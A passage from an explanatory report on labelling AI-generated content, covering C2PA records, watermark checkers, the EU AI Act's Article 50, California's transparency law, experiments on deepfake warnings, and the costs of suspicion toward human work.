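3. It signs the list and the hash with a secret digital key, and attaches them to the file with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If both are correct, nobody has altered the content or the record since the signing.

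A program that edits the file later can add its own signed record, so the file can carry a history of changes. The signature protects the record from tampering, but a dishonest signer could still enter false information.

Removing the whole record is easy. Taking a screenshot, for example, creates a new file without it. According to TechInformed, C2PA's "durable" credentials are meant to solve this by adding a watermark or a fingerprint of the content, which software can use to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere. This helps only if the watermark or fingerprint survives.

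### Looking for a hidden mark

Several companies opened checking tools to the public in 2025 and 2026. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, compared them:

| Checker | Accepts | Looks for | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, audio, video | SynthID in content from Google's AI | Heavy compression or filters, photographs of a screen |
| OpenAI | Images, audio | SynthID and C2PA records in content from OpenAI | Content that predates its watermark |
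| Meta | Images, audio, video | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Heavy cropping |
| TikTok | Images, video | Watermarks and C2PA records from its parent company's tools | Stripped records, damaged watermarks |

If one of these checkers finds a mark, that is good evidence that the company's AI generated or altered the file. If it finds nothing, the file may be genuine, may have lost its mark, or may come from another company's generator. Even if all four find nothing, someone may have used an openly available model on their own computer and switched off any marking.

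Detection can fail after ordinary edits. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, which people often do before reposting. Meta replied that its watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping could destroy it. Some free tools are also advertised as able to remove SynthID.

Few people look for hidden marks, and hardly anyone in the CNET survey used detection software. Most viewers will probably learn of these marks only if platforms read them automatically and display the result.

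Viewers therefore still have to fall back on unaided judgment, possibly in the hardest cases. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator without a watermark or strip the mark, whereas honest users have little reason to. Unmarked AI content may therefore be more deceptive than typical AI content. In an earlier experiment, people already missed most of the crisis videos from the two strongest generators. Viewers would do better to find out who first posted a clip and whether other people recorded the same event than to look at the clip for longer.

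### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, places separate duties on providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. It is narrower than the EBU's description, which says the article requires labels on all AI-generated or modified content.

Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, and must make the content detectable as AI-generated. The mark can be invisible to people, and it needs to be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover assistance with standard editing.

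Deployers must visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. In plainly artistic or satirical works, they must still disclose deepfakes but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to perceive the label without a tool. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media isn't legally a deployer and doesn't have to label it, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts does. A spelling check doesn't count as human review of a text, and nobody has to label content generated before 2 August.

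The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output if their systems were on the market before 2 August that year. That grace period has just ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice. Providers that follow it are generally expected to use several layers of hidden marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This makes sense because the layers fail in different ways. For example, a screenshot removes a signed record but may leave a watermark intact.

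California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, but a new version, Senate Bill 1000, became law on 30 September and applied immediately. It covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The earlier version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users.

These providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where technically feasible. It has to identify the provider and the system, give the time and date, and record whether the system created the content or altered it. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Meta's cropped images suggest that this standard will be hard to meet. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their own system. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts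 as a separate violation.

California no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The legislature said it was concerned that visible and hidden information might conflict and damage trust. Californians therefore depend more than Europeans on software to identify machine-generated content.

The table shows how the two laws would apply to some common cases.

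| Content | Visible label (EU) | Hidden mark (EU) | Hidden mark (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's realistic deepfake of a politician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A private person's deepfake on social media | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot's news article that nobody has reviewed | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot's news article that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for | No | Yes | No |
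| A student's essay from a chatbot | No | Yes | No |

A teacher in either place therefore can't expect a chatbot's essay to carry a label. An essay generated by a chatbot in Europe should contain a hidden mark, but rewriting the essay may remove the mark, and retyping it would remove any attached record.

California will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, show it to users and leave it in place, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), a summary of an earlier amendment of the bill. The duty begins on 1 January 2027 and should prevent platforms from stripping records, but they can't display a record that someone removed before uploading the file.

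### How people respond to warnings and labels

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed about 1,080 UK adults five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only real clips, and 34.1% of them noticed something "out of the ordinary". A second group saw one high-quality deepfake among the real clips, and 32.9% of them noticed something. The margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the deepfake may have made a few people suspicious, but most noticed nothing unusual.

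A third group saw the same clips as the second but was told beforehand that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else. Success was hard because it required judging all five clips correctly. Someone who judges each clip correctly 74% of the time would get all five right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ = 0.22). Slightly more than half the group chose a single clip, and roughly two in five of those people chose the deepfake, twice the rate expected from guessing.

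The experiment can't show whether the warning made people better judges, because the unwarned groups answered a different question. It also used only one deepfake, a famous one by a visual effects artist. Still, Lewis and colleagues sensibly conclude that a warning doesn't enable most people to find the fake themselves by looking more closely. Most people therefore have to trust the labeller, and some will refuse if they think the labeller is politically biased. People's confidence in their own ability didn't predict who succeeded.

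A general warning can also make people doubt real content as well as fake. Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues in which telling people that deepfakes exist made them less likely to believe videos, whether real or fake. As with phone calls in cloned voices, more suspicious viewers would catch more fakes but also reject more real videos.

Labelling individual items avoids some of this damage but may make unlabelled items seem more genuine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020, after experiments in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false ones seem slightly more accurate. Trusting unlabelled items more is reasonable when most AI-generated items are labelled. If 300 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and 80% of those carry labels, only 60 of the 760 unlabelled pictures are AI-generated, or 8%.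 If only 20% carry labels, the figure is 26%, close to the 30% in the whole feed. Viewers rarely know what share of AI-generated pictures is labelled, and even when the share is high, the unlabelled ones may include most of the deliberate deceptions.

Even a label that people notice and believe doesn't cancel the effect of what they have seen. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants who had been warned and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt. This is a reason for platforms to remove the most harmful deepfakes, such as faked confessions, instead of labelling them.

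Labels can also affect judgments unrelated to deception. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among participants who already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made. The poetry readers likewise marked down poems they believed were by AI.

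That reaction may be reasonable if people value human effort, but it could lead readers to distrust an accurate AI-generated diagram while still trusting a misleading photograph. This distrust also gives people who use AI a reason to hide it, so a voluntary labelling scheme may mostly drive audiences away from honest users.

### The cost of suspicion

Suspicion of AI is already affecting people's work. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and used an AI model to identify reviewers who suspected that a book was AI-generated. About 4.4% did. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, although that is only 13 of 37 reviews. It was about 3% across the other seven categories, and every category, including gardening, had at least one such review.

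Dibia didn't establish who had written the books, so these figures show how often reviewers suspected AI, not how often they were wrong. Some reviewers had strong evidence. They reported pasted chatbot responses or an author who didn't seem to exist, and several people independently made similar complaints about the same book. Others seem to have used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Readers of a book about chatbots may also be quicker to blame AI for its flaws because the subject is on their minds, or that category may contain more AI-generated books.

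The kind of evidence matters to an accused author. A chatbot's reply left in the text is an error that a human author would be very unlikely to make, whereas a reader who finds the prose generic is relying on style, which misleads most people. A simple test of such suspicions would be to count how often reviewers make the accusation about books published before ChatGPT, since those accusations are almost certainly false.

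An average rating can hide the problem. The book with the most accusations had 4.1 stars, even though half its critical reviews mentioned AI. Dibia deliberately collected the critical reviews that Amazon displayed most prominently, so the percentages don't apply to reviews in general, but they reflect what a hesitant buyer is likely to read.

On social media, suspicion that a post is AI-generated can directly reduce its author's audience. *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026) reports that more than a million people used LinkedIn's new button for reporting "AI slop" in its first month, and that this reduced the reach of such content by 40%. Showing low-effort posts to fewer people does little harm, whoever wrote them. But if users press the button because a post sounds like AI, people who naturally write in that style will lose readers too.

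In the same article, Cindy Shen, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, argues that constant scepticism is inefficient. Believing what we see used to save effort, she says, but now "we have to make skepticism our default". Shen compares this to pollution because platforms leave each user to deal with a problem that individuals didn't create.

People can also mistake real evidence for fakes, as they did with genuine receipts and crisis videos in earlier experiments. Someone whose insurance claim depends on a photograph of a receipt may now have to prove that a crease in it is real.

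Dishonest people can exploit this doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, a benefit known as the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on video may be able to discredit the footage without proving it is a deepfake, because viewers know deepfakes are possible and can't rule one out. Better public awareness of deepfakes, which is useful against forgers, could therefore also help liars.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When politicians falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation, their support rose if the scandal was reported in text, but the tactic was largely ineffective against video. They ran the experiments before convincing AI video became common, so the tactic may work better against video now.

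### Marking AI content or certifying genuine content

Most current rules focus on marking AI content. The main advantage is that generators can do this automatically, so a few large companies can mark a great deal of content without any effort from users. Photographers and writers who don't use AI don't have to do anything. Marking also works well for people who don't want to deceive anyone, such as a company that wants customers to know its presenter is AI-generated.

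Watermarking works badly against deliberate deception, because the deceiver can choose a generator that doesn't add watermarks. The absence of a watermark also doesn't prove that a video is genuine. A politician who claims that a genuine video is a deepfake can say that the forger removed the watermark.

Cameras can instead certify genuine recordings by signing them as they are made. An honest witness has good reason to keep the signature intact, and a forger gains nothing by removing it. If someone falsely denied that a video was real, a signed original would also be much better evidence than a viewer's opinion that it looks real. California will require manufacturers to offer a signing option on new recording devices from 2028, according to GovBuddy (2025).

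A camera can certify only that it recorded something. Someone could photograph an AI image on a high-quality screen and get a valid provenance record for the photo. The EBU found that photographing a screen could also hide a picture's SynthID watermark. People can stage scenes, too. Records may also put some witnesses at risk, for example if a file identifies the person who filmed police violence. C2PA data need not include a name, and California's law restricts what checking tools may reveal, but a frightened witness may still prefer to remove all the data.

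Certification could also give people a new reason to wrongly suspect human work. In the table, a feed again contains 700 real photographs and 300 AI images, and every mark is accurate.

| What carries a mark | Unmarked real photographs | Unmarked AI images | Share of unmarked pictures that are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| 80% of AI images | 700 | 60 | 8% |
| 20% of real photographs | 560 | 300 | 35% |
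| 90% of real photographs | 70 | 300 | 81% |
| 80% of AI images and 90% of real photographs | 70 | 60 | 46% |

While few cameras sign their pictures, a missing certificate is almost no evidence that a picture is machine-generated, but once most do, viewers would be right to suspect most uncertified pictures. The 70 genuine uncertified pictures would probably come from people with old phones, from archives, and from witnesses who removed the record for their own safety.

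Using both methods would reduce the number of unmarked pictures from 1,000 to 130. That would be a great improvement, but almost half of the 130 would be AI images, so a viewer who knew nothing else about an unmarked picture could do little better than guess whether it was AI-generated.

Writing is harder to certify than photography because nothing records where the words came from. Even a log of every keystroke doesn't prove authorship, since a person can retype a chatbot's answer. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the work give better evidence, as the organizers of the story prizes found, but collecting them takes time and exposes private material. Asking for them makes sense when a prize or a degree is at stake, but a gardening author accused of using AI in an Amazon review has nobody to show them to.
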